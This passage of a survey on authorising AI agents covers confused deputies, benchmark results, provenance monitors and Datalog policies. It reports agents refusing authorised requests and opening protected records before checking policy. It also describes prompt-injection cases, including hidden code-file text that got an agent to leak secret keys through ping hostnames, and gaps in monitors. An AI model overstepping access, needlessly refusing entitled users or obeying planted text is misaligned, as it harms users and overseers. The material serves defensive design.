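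The system still has to verify that a request marked "for Ana" is made on her behalf. If a shared assistant is allowed to act for all 200 employees and fills in the name itself, a mistake or a planted instruction could make it fill in the wrong one. The name should come from Ana's login, through ordinary program code or a token that the authorisation server issued after she logged in, and the language model should have no way to change it.

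There is no settled standard for any of this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) counts delegated authority among the long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise. In the United States, NIST published a concept paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and has used the public comments on it for a post on current practices. That post describes many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. A post on how to design such systems, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

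### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of the shared assistant's problem, from about eleven years before the paper, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the language to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

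Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to files there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code for debugging output was correct when written but became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for another purpose. To notice this, someone would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

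The general argument behind the story has three premises:

- The deputy, here the compiler, holds authority from more than one source. It could write the user's files because the user had run it, and it could write in SYSX because Tymshare had said so.
- The person making the request picks out the resource with a name that carries no authority. Anyone could type the name of the billing file.
- The system checks that name against everything the deputy may do, and the deputy has no way to say which authority it means to use.

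The check can't distinguish proper use from misuse because the operating system receives only (compiler, write, file). For a given file, this triple is identical whether the compiler is doing its own bookkeeping or carrying out a user's instruction, so the system must allow both or refuse both. *Confused Deputy*, a discussion thread, points out that the same problem arises with any way of referring to a resource, not just a text name, if the reference doesn't carry the necessary permission and the system silently applies the program's own.

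Tymshare gave the compiler write access to a whole directory, though it needed to write only one statistics file. Least privilege would have saved the billing records, but Hardy notes that the statistics file also needs protection, and a user could have named that one instead. In the version in *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, the compiler's job includes updating the billing file, so least privilege can't remove the permission that the attack uses.

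### Two replies, tried on send_email

Hardy proposes replacing file names, which carry no authority, with capabilities. The compiler would use its own capability to write to the statistics file, and a capability passed by the user to write any debugging output the user wanted. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, so the compiler would need no list of forbidden names. Hardy's paper became a standard reference for defenders of capabilities, including Miller, Yee and Shapiro in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003).

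Defenders of access control lists can instead have the deputy specify whose authority it is using. Tymshare tried this by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and the user's. When the compiler tried to open the billing file on the user's authority, the system correctly refused. But some programs soon needed to switch among more than two authorities, and the call covered only files, though programs also had other kinds of authority. Hardy concluded that capabilities had to be the foundation. He had a stake in that conclusion as senior architect at Key Logic, which built a capability-based operating system, and his report that such systems were smaller and fast enough rests on that company's experience.

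His complaint about the number of hats has lost some force, because identities of the form "assistant for Ana" provide one hat for every user. His complaint about other kinds of authority still applies, because Ana's assistant deals with a mail service, a calendar and perhaps a bank, and all of them would have to accept the same combined identities. If a programmer forgets to make a deputy switch hats, it also goes on using its own, wider authority. Forgetting to make it ask for a capability is easier to notice, because the deputy then can't open the file.

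Suppose the shared assistant's version of send_email has a third argument, the account to send from. Ana's colleague Carl asks the assistant to send an email from Ana's account telling Ben that Carl's expenses are approved. If the mail service receives only the assistant's identity, it sends the message. The table shows how the two replies handle this request and two attacks that use hidden text on the page Ana wants summarised.

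| Request | Access list with "assistant for …" entries | Capability passed with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Carl asks for an email from Ana's account | Refused, because "assistant for Carl" is not on her list | Refused, because Carl has no capability for her account |
| Hidden text asks the assistant to email a stranger | Allowed by a plain "send" entry | Refused if Ana's capability covers only mail to Ben |
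| Hidden text asks for an email to Ben about an invoice | Allowed | Allowed |

Carl's request is the classic case, and both replies deal with it. The capability does better with the stranger only because it happens to be narrower. An access list with the entry "send to Ben" would refuse that email too, so the result depends on how narrow the permission is and doesn't favour either approach.

Capabilities and access lists both fail on the invoice because a language model reads Ana's request and the text of the web page as one sequence and produces a call from the whole of it. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. The assistant already held Ana's capability and used it, so the web page didn't need to supply one. An access list would also allow the call, because the request is correctly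 labelled "assistant for Ana". To apply Hardy's idea here, the program around the model would need to record which text had influenced the call and prevent the page's instruction from being carried out with Ana's authority.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

These checks require someone to write a policy and connect it to the right records. A company might prefer to give its agent broad access and instruct it to look up the rules and decide whether the requester is entitled to what they ask for. This approach is plausible because recent models read policies well. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested it with simulated company systems that execute every call the agent makes.

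In one example, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy lets the agent make the payment or open the recipient's confidential bank record only if someone has verified the recipient. Each of the 100 main tasks comes as a pair of simulated worlds, one where the verification succeeded and one where it failed. The request is the same in both (apart from two older tasks, where the wording differs), so the agent has to use the company's records to find out whether the request is authorised. It passes a pair only if it completes the work in the world where the request is authorised and does nothing forbidden in either. Code scores the runs from a log of every call. An agent that chose at random in each world between refusing at once and doing the job perfectly would pass a quarter of the pairs on average.

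The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8%. Gemini 4 Neon was level with it at 59.3%, and the weakest configuration passed 10.3%. Four of the 11 did worse than the coin. The two leaders failed in opposite ways:

| | GPT 6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed, all 100 tasks | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Pairs passed, 42 tasks that restrict reading | 72.2% | 10.3% |
| Pairs passed, other 58 tasks | 50.9% | 94.8% |
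| Authorised requests explicitly refused or deferred | 31.8% | 7.3% |

Neon never took a forbidden action such as a payment, but it opened protected records before checking whether it was allowed to, and then correctly refused to go further. It would have passed 92.7% of pairs if such reads didn't count as failures. An ordinary test that checked only whether the payment went through would have missed the problem, even though the bank details had already reached a program with no right to them. Astra usually looked up the policy first but often stopped before reaching the record it needed to decide the request, so it refused people who were entitled to what they asked for.

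Across all the models, 78.3% of the violations in unauthorised worlds were premature reads of this sort, and four in five of those came at the agent's first step. Another 12.4% were actions taken without the necessary checks. The remaining 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that already had sufficient evidence. Zhao and Lin acknowledge that the proportions depend on the mix of tasks. A set with fewer restrictions on reading would have fewer premature reads.

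The pass rates need more caution. Zhao and Lin used trial runs of models to decide which tasks to keep, deliberately made later batches harder, and replaced five tasks after seeing results. The 100 tasks therefore over-represent tasks that models fail, and 59.8% is a poor estimate of how an agent would do on ordinary office work. Zhao and Lin base their causal claims on a separate set of tasks, which they finalised before running any model on it.

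That set includes 12 tasks that restrict reading, and Zhao and Lin ran four models on them with and without a short checklist. The checklist named the policy that applied and the conditions to confirm, but did not indicate whether the conditions held. The models passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of pairs without the checklist and between 97.2% and 100% with it. Twelve tasks is a small number, but the improvement was large and appeared in all four models. On 12 further tasks with no restrictions on reading, every model passed every pair even without the checklist. The models could evidently apply a rule once the checklist named it, but without that help they often failed to work out, before opening a record, that a rule might restrict opening it.

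These tests provide evidence about agents, since no service refused a call, but they also bear on where to put the decision. Whoever can write that checklist has already done much of the work of writing a policy for a decision point. The decision point could look up the verification record and refuse to release the bank details until the recipient had passed. An agent that asked for everything at once would then get an error for the bank record and could try again after the check, so asking too early would waste a call instead of leaking the details. Zhao and Lin also left out prompt injection and made all the records trustworthy, so the 97.2% to 100% figures come from tests in which nobody was trying to mislead the agent. They describe the agent's judgement as "one layer of defense" alongside technical enforcement. That judgement is probably most useful for conditions that nobody has yet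 written down, where a decision point has no rule to apply.

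## How finely access can be divided, from system calls to tool arguments

A decision point can apply a rule only if it receives the details the rule mentions. For example, it cannot apply a rule that allows messages only to Ben if the request does not include the recipient. The granularity of an access policy is the smallest difference between two requests that can change the decision.

Suppose the decision point receives only a description *v*(*q*) of each request *q*. If *v*(*q*₁) = *v*(*q*₂), the policy must allow both requests or refuse both. Hardy's compiler, which overwrote the billing records, had this problem. A level of checking cannot support a rule if two requests that the rule should treat differently have the same description at that level.

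### What the kernel receives

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program can't open a file or use the network by itself, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Suppose the send_email tool runs on Ana's laptop and reaches her company's mail server over an encrypted connection. Sending the summary to Ben then produces roughly these system calls:

1. connect() asks for a connection to the mail server's network address.
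2. write() passes the kernel a block of bytes to send. The tool has already encrypted them.
3. read() collects the server's reply, also in encrypted form.

Ben's address is inside the encrypted block. An email to a stranger produces the same calls to the same server, and neither the encrypted bytes nor their length reveals the recipient, so no rule at this level can limit the assistant to emailing Ben. The kernel can only allow or block the assistant's connection to the mail server. If the mail tool runs on another company's machine, the kernel on Ana's laptop can't even do that, because it handles only a connection to the tool's server, which calendar requests may also use.

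In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for agents using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. It recorded when an agent opened a file, connected to an address or started a program. To read what the agent exchanged with its language model, they had to attach to the encryption library outside the kernel, where the text is still readable. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions, concludes that kernel-level checks can enforce fixed rules on addresses, file paths and system calls but can't judge whether an action fits what the user wanted.

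The kernel can control access more finely when the important detail is an argument of the system call itself. If the assistant sent mail by running a command-line program with Ben's address in the command, the kernel would receive that address as plain text. *ClawLess* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' system calls, some of which need different permissions depending on their arguments. Its rules also have to account for pairs of Linux calls, such as open and openat, that do almost the same thing.

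Rules at this level are also very numerous. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, gives every process and resource a label, and it allows an operation only if a rule permits it for that pair of labels. One such rule is:

```
allow acct_t init_t:process sigchld;
```

One line in an access policy lets processes labelled acct_t send one kind of signal to processes labelled init_t. *Policy Description Language for Authorization Using Logic-Based Programming* (Hashimoto, Tsuii and colleagues, 2026, translated from their 2010 paper) reports that even the simplified default policy for individual users had nearly 40,000 lines of this sort. A person could understand any one line, but the combined effect of all of them was hard to judge. The test machine had about 15.1 million combinations of two labels and a type of object. Logic rules can shorten such a policy considerably.

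The figure of 40,000 is old, but the arithmetic behind it still holds. With *n* labels for processes and *m* for resources, there are *nm* pairs to consider, so splitting every label in two quadruples their number. Those lines would not have helped Ana, because none of them could have limited her mail to Ben.

### From the process to the recipient

Checks closer to the agent's task receive more useful descriptions of the requested action. The table shows the narrowest rule each level could apply to Ana's email, and what that rule would still let through.

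| Level of the check | Narrowest rule for Ana's email | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Only the assistant's program may use the network | Any traffic from the assistant |
| Network host | It may connect only to the mail server | Reading and deleting mail as well as sending it |
| Interface | It may use the service's "send" operation | Any message, from any account it can use |
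| Tool | It may call send_email and no other tool that changes anything | Any message, from any account it can use |
| Resource | It may send only from Ana's account | A message from Ana to a stranger |
| Argument | The recipient must be Ben | A misleading message to Ben |

Google's gmail.send scope is a rule about the interface. A tool often corresponds closely to one operation in a service's interface, but it may use several, such as saving a draft and then sending it.

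A check on tool calls also misses things that the kernel would catch. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent can escape tool-level monitoring with a single shell command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses a real case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran ping without asking because the rule approved that command by name, whatever its argument. Ping tests whether a computer is reachable. Hidden text in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and include them in the name of the computer to ping. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server.

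*ActPlane* (2026) tries to combine the benefits of both levels. Agents declare policies where the task's context is available, and the kernel enforces them on every path, including commands that a script starts indirectly. This slowed the agents by 1.9% to 8.4%. For Ana's errand, one coarse kernel rule could let the assistant's process connect only to a gateway that inspects tool calls, and the gateway could then check the recipient. The kernel rule would meet Anderson's condition that no request bypasses the monitor, and it wouldn't have to include anything specific to email.

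### Permissions on parts of a calendar or web page

Google's calendar scopes cover whole calendars. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a framework that can grant an agent a single month. An application arranges its resources in a tree, for example with years containing months and months containing days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as:

```
Year(2026)::Month(June), read
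```

A question mark stands for every value at that level, so Year(?)::Month(January) covers January of every year. Permission for a branch also covers everything below it.

Suppose the assistant asks for Ana's events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, and she has granted read access to January only. The check has three steps:

1. A permission function, which the calendar's developer writes, converts the call and its arguments into the permissions the call needs. It could list 46 separate days or round up to two whole months.
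2. The framework goes through the granted permissions for the same action and subtracts each from what the call needs. The developer writes the subtraction function too.
3. The framework allows the call if nothing remains. Here February remains, so it refuses, and the dashboard can show Ana what is missing.

The subtraction is safe only if it keeps every part of the need that the grant doesn't cover. Sharma and Grossman write that the check stays sound as long as the function never returns anything outside the original need, but this condition is too weak. A function that always returned nothing would satisfy it, and Ana's permission to read January would then let the agent read every other month too. The framework also can't detect a faulty permission function. If that function reports that a call needs January when the call also reads into February, the agent gets the extra days.

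AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a web browser. A configuration file links parts of a page to resources, and the framework covers the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent receives the page. Parts the file doesn't mention stay visible. Sharma and Grossman defend this as practical because pages contain thousands of elements, most of them items such as headings and logos. But it is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If Microsoft changes the layout of Outlook's calendar and an old entry in the file no longer matches, the agent may see the events, and no error message appears. Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining these mappings the most significant practical limitation.

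The tree also can't express every restriction directly. A mail service could treat recipients as resources and grant "send" for Ben alone. But allowing a checkout only below 200 dollars needs a separate resource, such as "checkout under 200 dollars", because permissions can't yet compare numbers. Dividing a calendar by date also separates the information imperfectly, since an agent allowed to read only this week's events can learn about next week from one marked "weekly".

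The evaluation has two demonstrations, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that uses Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. In the booking, permission to read June's calendar did not let the agent read July's or add an event on 29 June, and the agent needed a further permission to book a particular flight. The demonstrations show that one set of permissions can govern both an interface for programs and a web page. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately and measured no error rates, so the demonstrations do not show how often the mappings would be wrong in daily use.

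Access to stored facts can be divided even more finely. *Authorization of Knowledge-base Agents in an Intent-based Management Function* (Abdelrazek, Karaçay and Orlić, 2025) covers agents that manage mobile networks and share a knowledge base. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as a network component, "has latency" and a number. An agent's permission can cover a whole graph of facts, part of one, a single kind of relation or one triple, and the system checks this permission at every query. One rule tests whether an agent has asked for "any object" instead of naming the objects it needs. The paper reports no measurements.

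### Where an argument came from

Limiting the recipient to Ben works for one errand, but Ana may name someone else tomorrow, which would require a new rule. A rule can instead use the argument's provenance, the record of what influenced it. "The recipient must come from the user" needs no change when Ana names a new person. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that tracking provenance matters because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted sources.

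Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, build such rules into a monitor called PACT, for Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts. Their main example is almost exactly Ana's errand. PACT has a contract for each tool, which gives every argument one of six roles:

| Role | Examples | Trust that the value needs |
|---|---|---|
| Target | recipient, web address, file path | at least USER |
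| Command | shell command, query that changes data | USER or TRUSTED, depending on the tool |
| Credential | password, access key | TRUSTED |
| Content | message body, summary | EXTERNAL is enough |
| Selector | filter, identifier of an object | set cautiously for each tool |
| Control | flags such as "overwrite" | set cautiously for each tool |

The trust levels form an order:

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

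TRUSTED covers constants that the surrounding program supplies, USER covers what the user wrote, and TOOL_OUTPUT covers structured results from internal tools. Web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services count as EXTERNAL because an attacker may control them.

Each value *v* carries a tag with three parts: the set *O*(*v*) of sources that contributed to it, its trust level *τ*(*v*), and a set *B*(*v*) of obligations, which are conditions it still has to meet. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags as follows:

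merge(⟨*O*₁, *τ*₁, *B*₁⟩, ⟨*O*₂, *τ*₂, *B*₂⟩) = ⟨*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂), *B*₁ ∪ *B*₂⟩

The result keeps every source and takes the lower trust level, so an attacker can't make a web page's text more trusted by having the agent mix it with Ana's. (Keeping the sources also matters when text passes through several tools in one run.)

Before a call runs, PACT checks each argument *vᵢ* against the contract's entry for it. That entry gives a minimum trust level *τᵢ*ᵐⁱⁿ, a set *Fᵢ* of forbidden sources and a set *Rᵢ* of further obligations. The argument passes if all of these hold:

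- *τ*(*vᵢ*) ≥ *τᵢ*ᵐⁱⁿ
- *O*(*vᵢ*) ∩ *Fᵢ* = ∅
- every obligation in *B*(*vᵢ*) ∪ *Rᵢ* has been met

PACT blocks the whole call if any argument fails its check. In Ana's errand, Ben's address comes from her request and has USER trust, which is enough for a target. The summary combines her request with the page's text, so its trust is min(USER, EXTERNAL) = EXTERNAL, which is enough for content. Both arguments pass, so the agent sends the email. If hidden text on the page supplies a stranger's address instead, the recipient has EXTERNAL trust and PACT blocks the call.

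### Why one verdict for the whole call fails

Fan and colleagues prove that a coarser check can't get both of these cases right. They define a flat monitor as one that gives each tool a single label, "high" or "low". It allows every call to a tool labelled "low". It blocks a call to a tool labelled "high" if any argument's trust is below a fixed threshold. The proof compares two calls to send_email:

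| | Recipient comes from | Body comes from | Lowest trust in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's errand | Ana | web page | EXTERNAL |
| Attack | web page | web page | EXTERNAL |

The flat monitor's decision depends only on the tool and on whether any argument's trust level falls below the threshold. Both calls use the same tool, and the lowest trust level in each is EXTERNAL, so the monitor must either block Ana's legitimate email along with the attack or allow both. A contract that requires USER trust for the recipient but accepts EXTERNAL for the body allows Ana's email and blocks the attack.

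The result is correct, but it applies only to monitors that use nothing except trust levels. A check that compared the recipient with a list containing only Ben would also separate the two calls. It is less clear which existing systems the result applies to. Fan and colleagues treat two earlier defences, FIDES and CaMeL, as deciding on whole calls. FIDES attaches labels for trust and secrecy to data, hides untrusted tool results from the planning model, and checks the labels before consequential calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as using one model to plan without seeing tool results and a separate, isolated model to handle untrusted text.

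But FIDES can treat arguments differently. Costa, Köpf and colleagues, who built it, give an example in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) of a messaging tool whose recipient must come from trusted data, while the message may depend on a web search. The theorem is about this same distinction. FIDES can also relate one argument to another, by requiring that everyone who receives a message has permission to read the data in it. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may receive a summary of both.

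PACT also does not stop some attacks. If the assistant follows the hidden instruction to email Ben about an invoice, the email passes every check, because the recipient comes from Ana and PACT allows the body to come from the page. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful text in a permitted content argument and attacks that make the agent call a dangerous tool with trusted values.

### What the measurements support

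Fan and colleagues first tested the checking rule with perfect provenance, meaning that the monitor received the correct source of every value. They compared contracts of increasing precision. Ana's errand shows how these differ:

- **L0** treats the call as a single unit and blocks it if any argument is below TRUSTED. This blocks the email because even Ben's address has only USER trust.
- **L1** applies one threshold to all the arguments. If that threshold is USER, an email in Ana's own words can go through, but the summary can't.
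- **L2** sets a requirement for each role, so it allows the summary.
- **L3** adds exceptions in which a trusted procedure certifies a value for a particular role. The value keeps its record of sources, and the certificate doesn't count for other roles.

The share of legitimate actions allowed (utility) rose from 8.3% at L0 to 58.3% at L1 and 100% at L2 and L3. All four levels blocked every attack. The percentages are consistent with 1, 7 and 12 out of 12, so the set of legitimate actions was probably small. Fan and colleagues also designed the cases to mix trusted and untrusted arguments, the kind a flat monitor handles worst. The test confirms that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but it gives little evidence of how common such cases are.

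The AgentDojo results are a better guide to practice, because there the software had to write the contracts and work out the provenance automatically. On the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest, PACT and CaMeL both stopped all the attacks, and PACT completed more tasks:

| Model | Utility with no defence | Utility with CaMeL | Utility with PACT | Attacks that failed with no defence |
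|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

The gain over CaMeL is 8 to 16 percentage points across all three models. The 100% security result is weaker evidence than it appears, because PACT had only one to three successful attacks to prevent on each model. Of the 27 attacker goals, one succeeded against the undefended agent where its security score was 96.3%, and three where it was 88.9%. The models are also old, and the CaMeL figures come from Fan and colleagues' own integration of CaMeL into the benchmark.

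Results with a newer model suggest that fine labels can reduce utility much less than this. When Kolluri and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-5 on AgentDojo, it completed 57.1% of tasks without asking a person to approve anything. Their own version, PRUDENTIA, completed 72.7%. It uses the same enforcement but gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, so the model can avoid plans that the monitor would block. An agent without the labels completed 72.3%, but only if a person approved its consequential calls. These figures come from runs without attacks, and the setup differs from PACT's, so they can't be used to rank these systems against PACT.

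### The cost in rules and labels

PACT needed 74 contracts for AgentDojo's tools, and software generated them from the tools' descriptions. In a separate seven-day trial, setting up contracts for 15 tools took 75 minutes, or five minutes each. Setting up contracts is far less work than writing a policy of 40,000 lines, mainly because one contract serves every user and every task. Over the trial's 280 calls, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. It completed 99% of its checks in less than 272 microseconds.

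Assigning the right labels is harder. On 20 real MCP tools, the software assigned the correct role 87.1% of the time and the correct provenance 77.4% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, both labels would be right for about 67% of arguments. Many errors don't weaken security because PACT chooses the lower trust level when unsure, but the assistant then refuses legitimate work. Some arguments have no obvious role. For example, an argument called "query" may be harmless text in a search tool and a command in a tool that changes a database.

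Labelling errors do more damage when they all go the same way. When Fan and colleagues mislabelled half the roles at random, PACT still stopped 88% of attacks with its backup policies switched on. When they labelled every target as content, it stopped only 40%. A generator that consistently mislabels the term one company uses for "recipient" would produce errors of this kind, and anyone who reused its contracts would inherit them.

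Provenance is hard to determine because a language model's output doesn't show which words led it to choose a value. PACT's software first compares text, and gives USER trust to an argument that exactly matches something the user wrote. This can let through an argument that should be blocked. Suppose Ana gives the addresses of both Ben and Carl and asks the assistant to write to Ben but not to Carl. If text on the web page then leads the assistant to write to Carl, his address still matches Ana's message and would pass the check.

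Matching can also be too strict. If Ana writes only "Ben" and the assistant finds his address in her contacts, PACT blocks the address because it came from a tool, unless someone has marked the contact list as trusted. *AGATE* (2026), which describes another defence based on provenance, reports similar problems when agents legitimately rewrite arguments or reuse content. In *ToolFence* (2026), ordinary code labels each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model. A language model then judges the call with the help of these labels, under instructions to refuse when uncertain. Such a model can handle rewording, but nobody can guarantee that it will always apply the policy.

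When the labels can't settle a case, the remaining option is to ask the user. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. Because the email is untrusted, the user would have to approve all ten calls. PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to endorse the email once and then treat its contents as trusted. That saves nine questions, but if the user overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, that instruction becomes trusted too.

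## Access policies written as logic rules

Someone still has to write down a limit such as "the recipient must be a person Ana named". In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) recommend keeping such policies apart from the program, in a language made for authorisation. They argue that if the policy is written into the program, in this case the mail tool, a programmer can easily drop a "not" or nest two conditions wrongly, an auditor has to read the code to find out who may do what, and changing a policy means changing the software. Several authorisation languages descend from Datalog or resemble it.

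### Facts, rules and derivation

Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, describe it as a database query language that grew out of logic programming. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. Each fact puts one or more names into a relation:

```
acts_for(assistant, ana).
named(ana, ben).
reports_to(ana, ben).
reports_to(ben, dana).
reports_to(carl, dana).
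```

In order, these mean that the assistant acts for Ana, Ana named Ben in her request, Ana reports to Ben, Ben reports to Dana, and Carl reports to Dana. A rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. A variable can stand for any name, but it must stand for the same name throughout one rule.

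Suppose Ana's company lets an agent email anyone in its user's reporting chain, as long as the user named that person. Three rules are enough:

```
(1) chain(X, Y) :- reports_to(X, Y).
(2) chain(X, Z) :- reports_to(X, Y), chain(Y, Z).
(3) allow(A, R) :- acts_for(A, U), named(U, R), chain(U, R).
```

Rule 1 puts your manager in your chain, and rule 2 adds everyone in your manager's chain. Rule 3 allows agent A to email recipient R if A acts for a user U, U named R, and R is in U's chain.

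A Datalog engine starts from the facts and looks for every way to fill in the variables so that all of a rule's conditions are already known. It adds the conclusions to what it knows and goes through the rules again, until a round adds nothing new. Here the first round gives chain(ana, ben), chain(ben, dana) and chain(carl, dana). The second adds chain(ana, dana) and the permission for Ben. The third adds nothing, so the engine stops. The permission for Ben follows from these lines:

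| Line | Known | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | acts_for(assistant, ana) | fact |
| 2 | named(ana, ben) | fact |
| 3 | reports_to(ana, ben) | fact |
| 4 | chain(ana, ben) | rule 1 and line 3, with X = ana and Y = ben |
| 5 | allow(assistant, ben) | rule 3 and lines 1, 2 and 4, with A = assistant, U = ana and R = ben |

Suppose Ana moves to Carl's team, and the company replaces reports_to(ana, ben) with reports_to(ana, carl). The engine can now derive chain(ana, carl) and chain(ana, dana), but no longer chain(ana, ben). Line 5 therefore disappears and the decision point refuses the email, although Ana still named Ben and nobody has changed the rules.

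The rules can produce a wrong decision if the facts they use are wrong. Ordinary program code must therefore create the fact named(ana, ben) from Ana's own message. If the model could add facts, hidden text on a web page could cause it to add false ones.

### Rules compared with a list

In a company of 1,000 people with a single hierarchy, everyone but the head has one manager, which makes 999 reporting facts. The company could instead list every permitted pair of user and recipient. If chains average four people, that list has 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 entries. (Both versions also need the facts about who acts for whom and whom the user named.)

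The saving in size is modest, and the engine still derives all 4,000 pairs if somebody asks for them. The rules help more with maintenance. If a manager with 50 people below her gets a new boss, the company changes one reporting fact. With a list, it has to correct the entries of 51 people, and any outdated entry it misses remains a valid permission. The reporting facts are probably already in the personnel database, so nobody needs to retype them for the policy.

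### Why the engine always finishes

Rule 2 is recursive, meaning that its conclusion and one of its conditions use the same relation. This lets one rule cover chains of any length. Recursion can run forever in an ordinary program but not in Datalog, because Datalog rules can only use names that already occur in the program. With *n* names, a relation with *k* places can hold at most *n*ᵏ facts, so for 1,000 employees, the two-place relation "chain" can hold at most a million. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the evaluation must stop after a finite number of rounds.

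The same reasoning limits the running time. Rule 2 has three variables, so one round tries at most *n*³ combinations, or a billion for 1,000 employees. A real engine tries far fewer because it can look up a person's manager directly. For a fixed set of rules, the time grows at most as some power of the number of facts, a property called polynomial data complexity. The power depends on the rules, so an author can still write a slow policy by putting many unconnected variables in one rule.

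Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, chose Datalog for an agent monitor called FORGE partly because Datalog evaluation is guaranteed to finish, and the monitor must decide before each call runs. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. FORGE also lets policies call outside functions, for instance to process text, but the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to these. For example, a rule that could add 1 to a number, such as count(N+1) :- count(N), would produce new numbers forever.

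Prolog, the older logic language from which Datalog takes its syntax, has no such guarantee. It works backwards from a question and follows one line of reasoning as far as it goes before trying another. Suppose the author of the policy writes rule 2 with its conditions the other way round:

```
chain(X, Z) :- chain(X, Y), reports_to(Y, Z).
```

The order makes no difference in logic, but it can make Prolog loop forever. To check whether a stranger is in Ana's chain, Prolog first has to find someone who is in it, and it can keep applying the same rule to do so. It finds Ben before this happens, so the policy works in a quick test and hangs only when the correct answer is no. Hashimoto and colleagues, who restated a Linux access policy in logic rules, avoided the problem by using XSB, a Prolog system that records the queries it is already evaluating. Mistakes in the data can also cause loops.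 If the records wrongly show Dana reporting to Ben, Prolog can loop between the two forever even with the original rule 2, whereas a Datalog engine derives chain(ben, ben) and stops.

### Refusals and the word "not"

The three rules can only add permissions. Suppose the company also wants to stop agents from writing to people who have left:

```
(4) deny(A, R) :- acts_for(A, U), left_company(R).
(5) permit(A, R) :- allow(A, R), not deny(A, R).
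```

The decision point now lets an email through only if the engine derives "permit". If the facts include left_company(ben), the engine derives both allow(assistant, ben) and deny(assistant, ben), and rule 5 gives no permission because denial overrides permission. If the engine derives neither, rule 5 also gives no permission, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. FORGE uses the same order of precedence but lets whoever installs it choose the default, so a company can instead allow everything its rules don't prohibit.

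The engine can't evaluate "not deny" until it has finished deriving denials. If it applied rule 5 too early, it might grant a permission and then find the denial that should have prevented it. With some rules, waiting is impossible:

```
allow(A, R) :- request(A, R), not deny(A, R).
deny(A, R) :- request(A, R), not allow(A, R).
```

Each conclusion depends on the absence of the other. Allowing the request and denying it are both consistent with the two rules, so the policy doesn't determine which should happen. The usual remedy, stratified negation, requires the policy author to arrange the relations in layers. A rule may use relations from its own layer or a lower one, but it may use "not" only on relations from a lower layer. The engine completes each layer before it starts the next. In Ana's policy, "permit" belongs to the second layer and everything else to the first. The circular pair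 can't be layered, because "allow" and "deny" would each have to be above the other, so the engine rejects it.

### When a fact is missing

Using "not" this way relies on the closed-world assumption, that anything the engine can't derive is false. In *Data Integration*, Chomicki (2008) contrasts this with an open-world assumption, under which such a statement is unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a payroll database that is supposed to be complete better than it suits an agent whose facts come from several services, any of which may be late or incomplete.

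If Ben became Ana's manager this morning and the personnel department hasn't recorded it, the engine has no reports_to(ana, ben) fact from which to derive chain(ana, ben), and the decision point wrongly refuses her email. If Ben instead left the company yesterday and nobody has recorded left_company(ben), the engine derives no denial, and the assistant sends company business to someone who no longer works there. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that mistakes of this second kind, which wrongly allow access, may go unnoticed.

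The effect of a missing fact depends on where the policy uses it:

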